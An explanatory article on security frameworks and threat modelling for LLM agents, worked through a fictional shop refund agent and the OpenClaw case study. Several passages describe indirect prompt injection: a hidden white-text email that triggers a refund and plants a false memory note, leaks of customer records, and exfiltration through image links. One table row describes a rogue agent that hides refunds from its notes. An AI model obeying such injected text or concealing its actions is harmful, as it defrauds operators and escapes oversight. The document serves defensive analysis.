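# Security guidance for AI agents and how it maps onto formal control frameworks

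## Agents, threats, controls and audits

Security guidance for AI agents consists of threat lists, recommended safeguards and testing guides for organisations that run software agents built on large language models. Volunteers and industry groups write most of it. The best known of these groups is OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that started with web application security and now runs two large AI projects. Auditors and regulators mostly work from other documents: security catalogues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the criteria behind SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's safeguards. A company that deploys an agent often needs both the guidance, to find out what could go wrong, and the formal standards,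 to show customers or regulators that it has addressed those risks. The two use different terms and divide the material into items differently, so someone has to map one onto the other.

### What an agent consists of

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. An LLM agent, or agent for short, is a system in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over several steps. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the prompt (the text that goes into the model), scans the output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.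 This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the code ends the loop.

Besides the model, a security reviewer will want to see the agent's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The developer describes the job in the instructions, which are written in plain language near the top of the prompt. Tools are functions such as "send an email" or "query the database". Memory is whatever the scaffolding stores and feeds back into later prompts. Permissions are what the tools' credentials allow, and administrators set them outside the model, much as they do for human staff.

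The level of autonomy that makes a system an agent is subjective. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* applies the word to a spectrum, from a camera that opens a door to systems that plan and run in loops without human intervention. It advises assessing a system's properties rather than its label: whether the model can trigger actions, what harm those actions could do, whether untrusted data comes in, and whether anything can send data out.

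The boundary of the system matters more for an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that wrote AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and sells insurance on them. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), separates the agent from the "agentic system" around it, which includes prompts, memory, tools, permissions, human approvers and the production environment. AIUC argues that tests of the bare model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under adequate control. That seems right, because the same model can be connected to a tool that reads the weather or to one that pays out money.

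A tool protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A), is a shared format that agents use to find and call tools or other agents. Under MCP, a program known as a server lists tools with plain-language descriptions, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them.

### The example agent

The example is a fictional agent that answers customer email for an online shop. It reads the messages and attachments sent to the shop's support address, which anyone on the internet can write to. It also reads order records and its own notes from earlier conversations.

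The shop runs one MCP server with five tools: read email, send a reply, look up an order, keep notes and issue a refund. The server holds the credentials, so the model never sees them. They are an account for the support mailbox, a read-only login to the order database and a payment key. None of these belongs to the customer who is writing. The database login can read every customer's orders, because the shop cannot know in advance who will write, and the payment key can refund any order.

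Memory is one file of notes per customer, with entries such as "parcel lost in March, prefers vouchers". When a customer writes again, the scaffolding puts their file into the prompt.

Refunds of up to 200 euros go out immediately, and the server holds larger ones until an employee approves them. The server's code enforces this limit on each refund separately. The requirement that the customer must have complained about a real and recent order appears only in the agent's instructions.

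### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes the two forms by attacker, who is the system's user in direct injection and whoever owns or supplies the outside content in indirect injection. An injection emailed to the example agent counts as indirect, since the shop operates the agent and the correspondent only supplies text.

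The attack works because the model processes everything it receives as one sequence of text. For each email, the scaffolding joins the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the notes on the customer, the message itself and the results of any lookups. Developers can put headings or tags between these pieces, but those are also text in the sequence from which the model calculates what comes next.

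In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the visitor's input as data whatever it contains. An LLM has no such separation between data and instructions, because inside it there is only ever the "next token". He gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. An attacker could do the same to the example agent with an email that says, in white text on a white background, that this customer qualifies, and tells the agent to refund 190 euros and record in the notes that future claims need no check. If the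 attack succeeds, that note will remain after the conversation ends.

He argues from how the models work that injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way the database attack was. He grants that developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise the developers' instructions or by marking untrusted passages. He is more sceptical of filters for known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. He thinks a better comparison is with a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. In the shop example, the MCP server holds a payment key that the attacker sending the email lacks.

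When the model follows the wrong text, the damage depends on what its tools can do, so the most important safeguards are ordinary code around the model. David C cites a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would remove the refund tool from the example agent as soon as a customer's email entered the prompt, and the agent could no longer do its job. The shop has instead accepted the risk and limited it to 200 euros per refund.

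The example agent puts data at risk as well as money. The OWASP AI Exchange, again drawing on Willison, lists three conditions for a leak of sensitive data: an attacker can get text into the model, the model or a connected agent can reach the data, and something can send the data out. The agent meets all three because it reads strangers' emails, has a login to every order and can send replies.

### From a risk to a control to a check

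A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. One entry for the example agent would describe a threat to the shop's money. Anyone with an email account could send a message with hidden text that makes the agent use its refund tool, and the shop could lose up to 200 euros per refund.

A risk list sets out what tends to go wrong across many systems, and the reader has to work out which entries apply. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a community of more than 30,000 members, publishes "Top 10" lists of risks for LLM applications and agents. OWASP AI Exchange contributors describe the LLM list as intentionally incomplete and meant for quick awareness. For assessing an application, they recommend another OWASP product, the AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels of strictness. MITRE, a US non-profit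 that runs research centres for the government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. All of these threat lists, controls and test guides are community guidance, and none comes with an audit.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk and whose presence somebody can check. NIST's glossary definition of *security control* adds a purpose, which is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST groups candidate controls for agents by where they apply. Some make the model more resistant to injection. Others apply to the system around it, such as tool restrictions or continuous monitoring, or rely on people, such as approval for consequential actions. The example agent's 200-euro rule uses code to decide when a person must step in. The sentence in its instructions about real and recent orders is much weaker, because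 an assessor can confirm that it is there but it works only as long as the model follows it.

A control framework is a published catalogue of controls or requirements against which assessors examine an organisation. NIST's SP 800-53, the general catalogue for US government systems, is the largest in common use. It covers far more than AI, so it needs an overlay, which selects and adapts controls from a general catalogue for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers pick controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, add advice for implementers and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, if the catalogue requires organisations to review access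 rights at an interval they choose, an overlay for agents that handle payments could set that interval at thirty days.

NIST has proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both as proposed use cases and offered an outline only for predictive AI. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI.)

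A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one document to those of another. It saves work by showing a company that already meets one standard how much of the next it may have covered. NIST (2020) publishes several crosswalks for SP 800-53 but cautions against assuming that linked entries are equivalent, since the matches are not always one to one and the analysis behind them can be subjective. A row might link prompt injection on an OWASP list to the SP 800-53 control on least privilege, which limits each account to the access its task requires. That link is sound because an account with less access can do less damage, but the shop could implement the control in full and still lose 190 euros to an instruction injected in white text.

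An audit produces a record of what somebody checked in one system, which neither a risk list nor a catalogue contains. AIUC describes a hypothetical case, close to the example agent, in which the risk is an unauthorised refund. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within its assigned authority and transaction limits. The evidence that the company has built this is the tool configuration, the limits, the records of tool calls and, optionally, human approval for sensitive actions. An independent tester then attempts actions outside the agent's authority, and a report records the findings, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. The company, not the assessor, makes the final decision on whether that risk is acceptable.

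### What an assessor vouches for

An audited control is one that an independent assessor has tested against stated criteria. One of the two main forms of assessor's report is a certificate that an organisation conforms to a standard. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. For ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, certificates come from accredited certification bodies, meaning certifiers that another body has vetted. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two stages, a review of documents and design followed by an evaluation of how the management system operates. The certificate lasts three years.

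Attestation ends in a signed opinion. In a SOC 2 engagement, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an independent accountant examines a company's statement about its controls and reports on whether that statement is accurate. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. This distinction between design and operation applies to audits generally.

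To assess the design of the 200-euro rule, an assessor would read the server's code and consider whether the rule, working as written, prevents large refunds from being paid without a human decision. To assess its operation, the assessor would sample refunds above 200 euros from the January to June payment log and check each for an approver's name. If every name is there, the rule worked for those six months. Its design is still too weak for what the shop wanted, because the rule never adds refunds up and could have let through eleven refunds of 190 euros to the same person.

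Evidence collected over a period is harder to interpret for agents. OWASP AI Exchange contributors point out that a new model version, a reworded prompt or an extra tool can invalidate earlier test results, so a log from January may describe what is effectively a different system. AIUC-1 includes quarterly technical retests between annual audits. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

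The frameworks differ just as much in scope. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses how an organisation governs AI as a whole, while AIUC-1 applies to a specific deployment. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits against both and so has a commercial interest in his view that they complement each other. SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls and, according to Zeltser, leaves out the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets. Zeltser also finds that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what to submit for certification.

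AIUC writes the standard, accredits its own auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which raises the question of who oversees AIUC. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies that take fees from the companies they rate. The founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. This argument has some merit, but only for agents that AIUC also insures.

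Some schemes use one name for both self-declaration and independent assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes an AI Controls Matrix and a public registry of companies that report against it. In the scheme described in its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company at Level 1 fills in a questionnaire about its own service, without a third-party audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment. Companies at both levels are listed in the same registry.

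The main publishers compare as follows.

| Publisher | What it publishes | Does anyone audit against it? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Top 10 risk lists, guides for building and testing agents, incident round-ups | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Threats and controls for all kinds of AI; contributes text to ISO and EU standards | No |
| MITRE | ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI | No |
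| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix, STAR for AI registry | Yes at Level 2; Level 1 is self-assessment |
| NIST | SP 800-53 and its planned AI overlays; AI Risk Management Framework | SP 800-53: yes, chiefly for US government systems. The AI framework has no certification path |
| ISO, jointly with the IEC | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Yes, accredited certification bodies |
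| AICPA | Criteria for SOC 2 | Yes, independent accountants, by attestation |
| AIUC | AIUC-1, a standard for agents | Yes, auditors that AIUC itself accredits |

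## How the OWASP risk lists are made and what they contain

The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes two Top 10 risk lists that matter for agents. The Top 10 for LLM Applications is in its third edition, which OWASP (2026) released on 3 August 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications first appeared in December 2025. Both are based mainly on consensus among experts who build, attack and defend these systems about which risks matter most.

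The LLM list covers a model that works as a component inside an application, such as one that summarises documents for a person to read. The agentic list covers models that work as actors, which Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, reports that OWASP defines as models that can call tools, keep their memory from one session to the next and cause effects in other systems. The example agent fits that description, but it is also an application with a model inside, so the shop should follow OWASP's advice and read both lists. The lists also overlap, because the third entry on the LLM list, Excessive Agency, is about the damage a model can do through its tools.

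### The ten agentic risks

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario outline how the risks arise. The last column of the table applies each risk to the example agent.

| Entry | How it happens | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions in content replace the agent's task | An email turns a complaint into a refund for the attacker |
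| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | It pays eleven refunds of 190 euros, each under the limit |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked or overly broad credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | It reads a stranger's order, because its login covers every customer |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | The shop connects an outside MCP server whose tool descriptions contain instructions |
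| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Plain-language input ends up running as code | Little exposure, since none of the five tools is meant to run code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory changes later behaviour | A planted note says that future claims need no check |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | No exposure while the agent works alone |
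| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through automated steps and grows | A wrong "parcel lost" note leads to a refund, then to a false claim against the courier |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | An employee approves a 900-euro refund because the agent's summary sounds convincing |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts on aims of its own or conceals what it does | It issues refunds nobody asked for and leaves them out of its notes |

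The entries overlap because some describe a cause and others an effect. For instance, the white-text email to the shop falls under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* finds that prompt injection contributes to six of the ten risks. That is a good reason to plan for injection early, but a count of risk categories doesn't measure how many real attacks begin with an injection.

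Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that "these are not theoretical risks". Their post gives an example for six entries, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. It gives none for identity abuse, forged messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust, so a reader of the post has only the experts' judgement that those four risks are real.

That judgement drew on more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, according to OWASP's press release for the list (2025). A review board then evaluated the result. Its members included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Neither the press release nor the post mentions a vote or a scoring rule, so the numbering doesn't show that ASI01 is measurably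 worse than ASI10.

Many of the contributors also sell security products. The press release carries endorsements from many vendors, including the security company Human, which uses its endorsement to advertise its own product for governing agents. Far more of the people involved therefore gain when buyers worry more about agents than when they worry less, though this doesn't make any entry wrong.

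### The LLM list and what moved

The LLM list does have a published ranking method, and its 2026 order differs a good deal from that of 2025.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including instructions hidden in images or audio |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel, including logs and tool calls |
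| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | Damaging actions that become possible when a model has too many tools, permissions or freedoms |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, training data, add-ons or platforms |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with data that the model learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks the service or lets an attacker clone the model |
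| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | Extraction of instructions, tool descriptions or other material that users do not normally see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the prompt |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Model output that other software runs or displays without checking it |

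Most of the movement in the ranking comes from four entries. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, and Improper Output Handling fell five places. Four more entries each dropped one place as others moved past them, but stayed in the same order relative to each other.

Excessive Agency rose because the votes and the incident data both supported a higher rank. The entry covers an agent that can send email when it only needs to read it, or one that deletes files without asking anybody. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the new rank. He told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own weaknesses, so limiting that agency makes the system less secure. His argument has some force for an agent that maintains software, but much less for the example agent, because repairing a weakness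 would not recover a refund already paid to a stranger.

Improper Output Handling fell to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it became more urgent. The ranking can't establish that, because the entry could have come tenth whether poorly handled output had become more or less dangerous since 2025.

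The new order creates a problem for anyone who built a test plan or questionnaire on the old one. Respan points out that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and now means Unbounded Consumption. An audit finding that cites "LLM06" without a year could send the reader to the wrong risk. The 2026 edition gathers its links to other frameworks in one appendix and states the version of each, which should make such mix-ups easier to avoid.

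### Three-quarters votes, one quarter incidents

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, according to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to sort, so the ranking omits the other 1,075, or about 14%. If vague records are more common for some risks than for others, the ranking will understate those risks.

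The community vote counts for about 75% of the result and the incident data for about 25%. The project leads said the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They also said 25% is enough to move an entry "by a tier" where belief and evidence are far apart. Giving the incident data less weight is a sensible precaution with a first dataset, but the 25% figure is a judgement and does not follow from the data.

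OWASP (2026) says in a press release that it tested expertise against incidents, but doesn't say how it combined the two. The longer accounts by ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) give the weights, 75% for votes and 25% for incidents, but no formula. The simplest formula would be a weighted average of the ranks. Voters placed Misinformation near the bottom, and the incident count placed it near the top. If those ranks were ninth and second, the average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, which is consistent with its final seventh place.

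The same formula does not produce Prompt Injection's first-place ranking. Voters ranked it first, but incidents alone would have put it eleventh or lower, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure was the one entry with the same rank in votes and incidents. If it was second on both, it would average 2 and take first place from Prompt Injection.

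OWASP therefore probably combined scores or sorted entries into bands, since either method lets a clear lead in the vote outweigh a poor incident count. Suppose Prompt Injection scored 100 with voters and 20 on incidents, and its nearest rival scored 75 on both. If incidents counted for a quarter of the total, Prompt Injection would win with 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 points. If they counted for a third, it would drop to about 73 and lose. These scores are invented, and measuring how much the top of the list depends on the weights would require the real ones.

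### Is prompt injection rare or well defended?

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the list's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could well be true, but the same explanation could be given for any low count. If high counts are also taken as evidence that a risk is serious, no count could be evidence against the experts' ranking.

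An injection shows up in the data only if an attacker tries it, it gets past the defences, and somebody notices it, works out the cause and reports it publicly. The classifier then has to file the report under Prompt Injection. A low count could come from any of these steps.

The last step deserves more suspicion than it has received, because one incident can fit two categories. If an injected email makes the example agent send one customer's address to another customer, the cause is Prompt Injection and the effect is Sensitive Information Disclosure. A classifier that allows one label per incident can record only one of these, and a short public report is more likely to describe the effect. OWASP's finding that injection contributes to six of the agentic risks suggests that injection incidents could often be labeled by their effects instead.

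To show that safeguards are stopping attacks, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes. The shop could spend a year logging every email that contains hidden instructions. If it found 400 and two led to a refund, the safeguards would appear to be working, whereas a year with no attempts would suggest a smaller risk, at least for this shop. To check this, the shop would still have to send the same 400 emails to a test copy of the agent with the safeguards switched off. If only two succeeded there as well, the attacks were weak and the safeguards made no difference.

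Comparing companies would also help test whether defences explain the low count of injection incidents. OWASP credits "mature teams" with holding injection off, but many companies that deploy LLMs have no such team. If defences explain the low count, these companies should have regular incidents. They may be having them without noticing, in which case the low count reflects poor detection as well as good defence.

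Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That makes it hard to credit defences for the low count of public reports, unless the safeguards around the model provide most of the protection. One year's count does not support the conclusions that vendors have drawn from it. Invicti says low counts mean the defences are working, while Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells penetration tests, takes them to mean that exploitation in production is "increasingly rare".

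Prompt injection probably still belongs at the top. The best reason, which David C gives in writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, is that a model has no internal separation between instructions and data. This is true for every agent that reads text from outsiders, regardless of how many incidents are recorded in a database.

### Why misinformation ranked low with voters

Misinformation produced the widest gap between votes and incidents. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, also from a security vendor, suggests that this is because practitioners think about attackers, and many of these failures happen without one, when the model is wrong and something downstream acts on its output. The example agent might misread a courier's message, record a parcel as lost and refund an order that arrives the next morning. A security team may never hear of it, because it looks like a customer service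 mistake to the shop.

This explanation is plausible and fits how agents have changed the problem. In a chat window, a person still has to act on a wrong answer, but an agent can act on one immediately. Mend.io overreaches when it calls these the most expensive failures on record, because OWASP counted incidents and did not measure their cost.

The mix of sources could also have produced the gap. A vulnerability database lists software flaws, many of which may never have hurt anyone, while a harm database lists events, including cases where someone relied on something a chatbot invented. The more records OWASP took from the harm database, the higher Misinformation would rank, regardless of how common it actually is. Checking this would require OWASP to publish separate counts for each source, which might show Misinformation ranking high in one and nearly absent from the other.

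The votes and the databases may also cover different kinds of risk. A practitioner asked about "security risks" may leave out accidental errors by the model, which the harm database includes. If so, the difference is over what belongs on the list, and better data would not resolve it.

### What votes and incident counts leave out

Neither votes nor incident counts measure how often a risk occurs per deployment. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents of one kind from a million chatbots and 40 of another kind from a thousand payment agents. The first kind has the higher count, but the second is 400 times as frequent per system. To compute this rate, OWASP would need to know how many systems of each type are running and for how long, and public incident databases don't record that.

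What counts as one incident also varies. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, has 7,725 entries, about as many as OWASP's collection, though the similar size does not show that OWASP used it. According to its documentation, the dataset accepts real breaches, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and red-team findings. It also includes one entry for each type of probe in garak, a program that scans LLMs for weaknesses. Its maintainers merge records that share a vulnerability number, so a flaw that attackers exploited at a thousand companies could count as one entry, the same as an attack carried out only in a laboratory.

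Reports of real events are also biased. MIT uses an LLM to process reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and warns that some sampling bias is inevitable because people submit the reports voluntarily. For example, a company that can absorb the loss from a few bad refunds has little reason to report them.

The vote has its own weakness because the voters have already read the list. Prompt injection has ranked first since 2023, and that ranking has led to three years of training courses, products and conference talks. When practitioners put it first again in 2026, some were reporting what they see at work, but others may have been repeating what OWASP taught them. Publishing the results by job, with people who investigate incidents listed separately from people who sell products, would help distinguish the two.

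The lists are still useful for their intended purpose of making sure that a team has not overlooked a common way to fail. But a company can misjudge its risks if it copies the ranks into its own risk register as if they were probabilities. In the example agent, Unbounded Consumption would rank above Misinformation, although the shop can cap its model bill with one setting and has no comparable way to stop the agent from misreading an email.

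## How a threat model for an agent is built

A team has to analyse an agent's design to find out which of the Top 10 risks apply to it and how each could occur. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to agent threats and mitigations, starts from four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

In practice, a team builds a threat model in six steps. It draws the components and the data that flows between them, marks the trust boundaries, identifies what needs protecting and who might attack it, lists the threats, rates them, and decides how to treat each one.

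### Drawing the shop's agent

Most methods begin with a data flow diagram. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) lists the diagram's elements as processes, data stores, data flows, trust boundaries and external entities, which are people or systems outside the design. In the example agent, the processes are the scaffolding, the model and the MCP server. The data stores are the mailbox, the order database and the notes. The external entities are customers, the employee who approves large refunds and the payment company.

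A trust boundary is where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. One runs between the internet and the mailbox. Another runs between the model and the MCP server, and it is easier to miss because the shop operates both. A stranger's email can shape the model's tool requests, so the server should trust a request no more than it would trust the email.

The shop's assets are its money, its customers' data, the accuracy of its notes and its ability to answer mail. Possible attackers include a dishonest customer and an outsider who has never bought anything. The list of threats must also include mistakes by the model, which can misread an honest email and do the same damage as an attacker.

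### Enumerating threats

STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, is a common starting point for enumeration. Its letters stand for six types of threat.

| Type | Meaning | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An attacker forges a customer's address and asks about her order |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An email plants a false sentence in the notes |
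| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | The shop cannot show which email led to a refund |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of long emails use up the model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing more than one's rights allow | A correspondent gets the agent to use the payment key |

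The team considers which STRIDE threat types apply to each element of the diagram. For an external entity, according to Tuma and colleagues, these are spoofing and repudiation. Neither covers a dishonest customer who emails under his own name, denies nothing afterwards, and uses the text of the email to control the agent. The result falls under another STRIDE category, elevation of privilege, but an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason to connect that category with a customer's email.

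Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE needs extra categories for poisoned data, attacks on models and the behaviour of autonomous agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, compares STRIDE with a catalogue of 48 threats derived from Huang's framework. The study ran STRIDE-GPT, a threat-modelling program, once on each of five deployment designs, and an LLM judge checked the results against the catalogue. The program found 32 of the threats, or two-thirds, at least in part. The missing third is a rough measure of the difference between the two methods, but it doesn't show how many real threats STRIDE misses.

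*ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a platform that adds agent threats to STRIDE and automates threat modeling. Several fine-tuned models analyze the system diagram, and an LLM merges their predictions. This could save a lot of time, but models trained for the same task may miss the same threats, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list of threats is complete.

OWASP's own taxonomy lists threats that agents introduce or make worse. Version 1.1, from December 2025, has 17 of them, numbered T1 to T17, each with example attacks and mitigations. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as a minor update to match the Top 10 for agents. To find the relevant entries, a team answers six questions about whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, and works with other agents. The shop would answer yes to all but the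 last. That removes only three of the 17 threats, so the questions are more useful for reminding a team where to look than for narrowing the list.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to groups of agents. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, from a website that adapts the guide, describes its cases as plausible scenarios, not incidents. They show how to do the analysis but not how often such attacks happen. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies gaps in the guide, including unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. The shop would need to consider these if it had a second agent handle refunds.

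Threat numbers above T15 can also mean different things in different documents. In MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, from the same website, the core list stops at T15, and T16 to T47 belong to a separate catalogue. In OWASP's version 1.1, T16 is abuse of the protocols between agents and T17 is a compromised supply chain. A finding labelled "T16" therefore needs the name and version of the document that the number comes from.

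Huang's MAESTRO framework, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem", where agents meet users and business applications. The team looks for threats within each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the container that runs an agent and plants bad data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model.

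Going layer by layer brings in parts of the system that a quick diagram might leave out, such as the shop's logs, which hold customers' emails and which an attacker might alter to hide a refund. It also leads to repetition, and denial of service appears under four layers in Huang's list of about fifty threats. OWASP recommends that teams choose a method that suits them and points to MAESTRO's extensions for agents. Huang is a core contributor to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, so OWASP's mention of MAESTRO is not an independent endorsement.

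STRIDE's categories mostly describe the results of an attack, whereas the techniques in MITRE ATLAS help a team trace the steps that lead to them. For example, a team that has written down "false sentence in the notes" can use ATLAS to identify how an attacker could put it there, then check whether each method would work against this agent.

### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the harm. Its four-stage method follows the general approach of NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30. A team using it first draws the system and lists its assets. Each asset's owner then rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability as Low, Moderate or High.

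In the third stage, the team draws an attack tree for each serious harm. The harm is at the root, and below it are the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve to cause it. Each objective branches into techniques, and each technique into vectors, which are routes through this particular system, such as a hidden instruction in a support email. The team consults catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and others at this stage.

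The fourth stage is rating. Each vector gets one rating for how well the attacker's ability matches the skill required and another for how likely the attack is to succeed against existing controls. A lookup table combines the two into a likelihood. For the whole scenario,

likelihood = the minimum, over all objectives, of the highest vector likelihood within each objective.

The reasoning is that an attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but cannot skip any of them. Risk is likelihood times impact, each rated Low (1), Moderate (2) or High (3), so scores run from 1 to 9.

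Taking the minimum can overstate the risk when an attack needs two steps, because the chance that both succeed is never greater than the chance of the harder one. When there are several alternative routes, taking the maximum can understate the risk, since the chance that at least one works may be higher than the chance for the best route alone. Van hamme and colleagues concede that scores may be too low when several moderate routes interact, and they advise teams to look at the full set of routes as well.

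The test case for the method was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run shell commands, browse the web, send messages and remember things between sessions. In the scenario, a developer who runs a small booking platform instructs the agent over Telegram, a messaging app, and lets it answer customers' email. The agent can also write to the live database. The threat model lists nine harmful outcomes, eight of them rated High for impact. The scores for three of these outcomes show what each control changed.

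| Harm | Default score | Change to the design | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious customer's email makes the agent leak other customers' records | 9 | Run shell commands in a container with no network access | 9 |
| The same leak | 9 | Restrict email recipients and clean links in the agent's messages | 3 |
| Instructions on a web page trigger a huge database query that stops the platform | 9 | Limit the cost and duration of queries | 3 |
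| The model writes a wrong query and corrupts bookings, with no attacker involved | 6 | Give the agent a read-only database login | 3 |

The container made no difference to the leak score because it blocked only one way for data to get out. The agent's messaging tool runs outside the container and could still email the records. The agent could also put data into the web address of an image in a Telegram message, and the developer's app would send that data to the attacker by loading the image. To lower the score, the developer has to deal with all of these routes. The chance of a successful injection stayed High because the agent has to read customers' emails.

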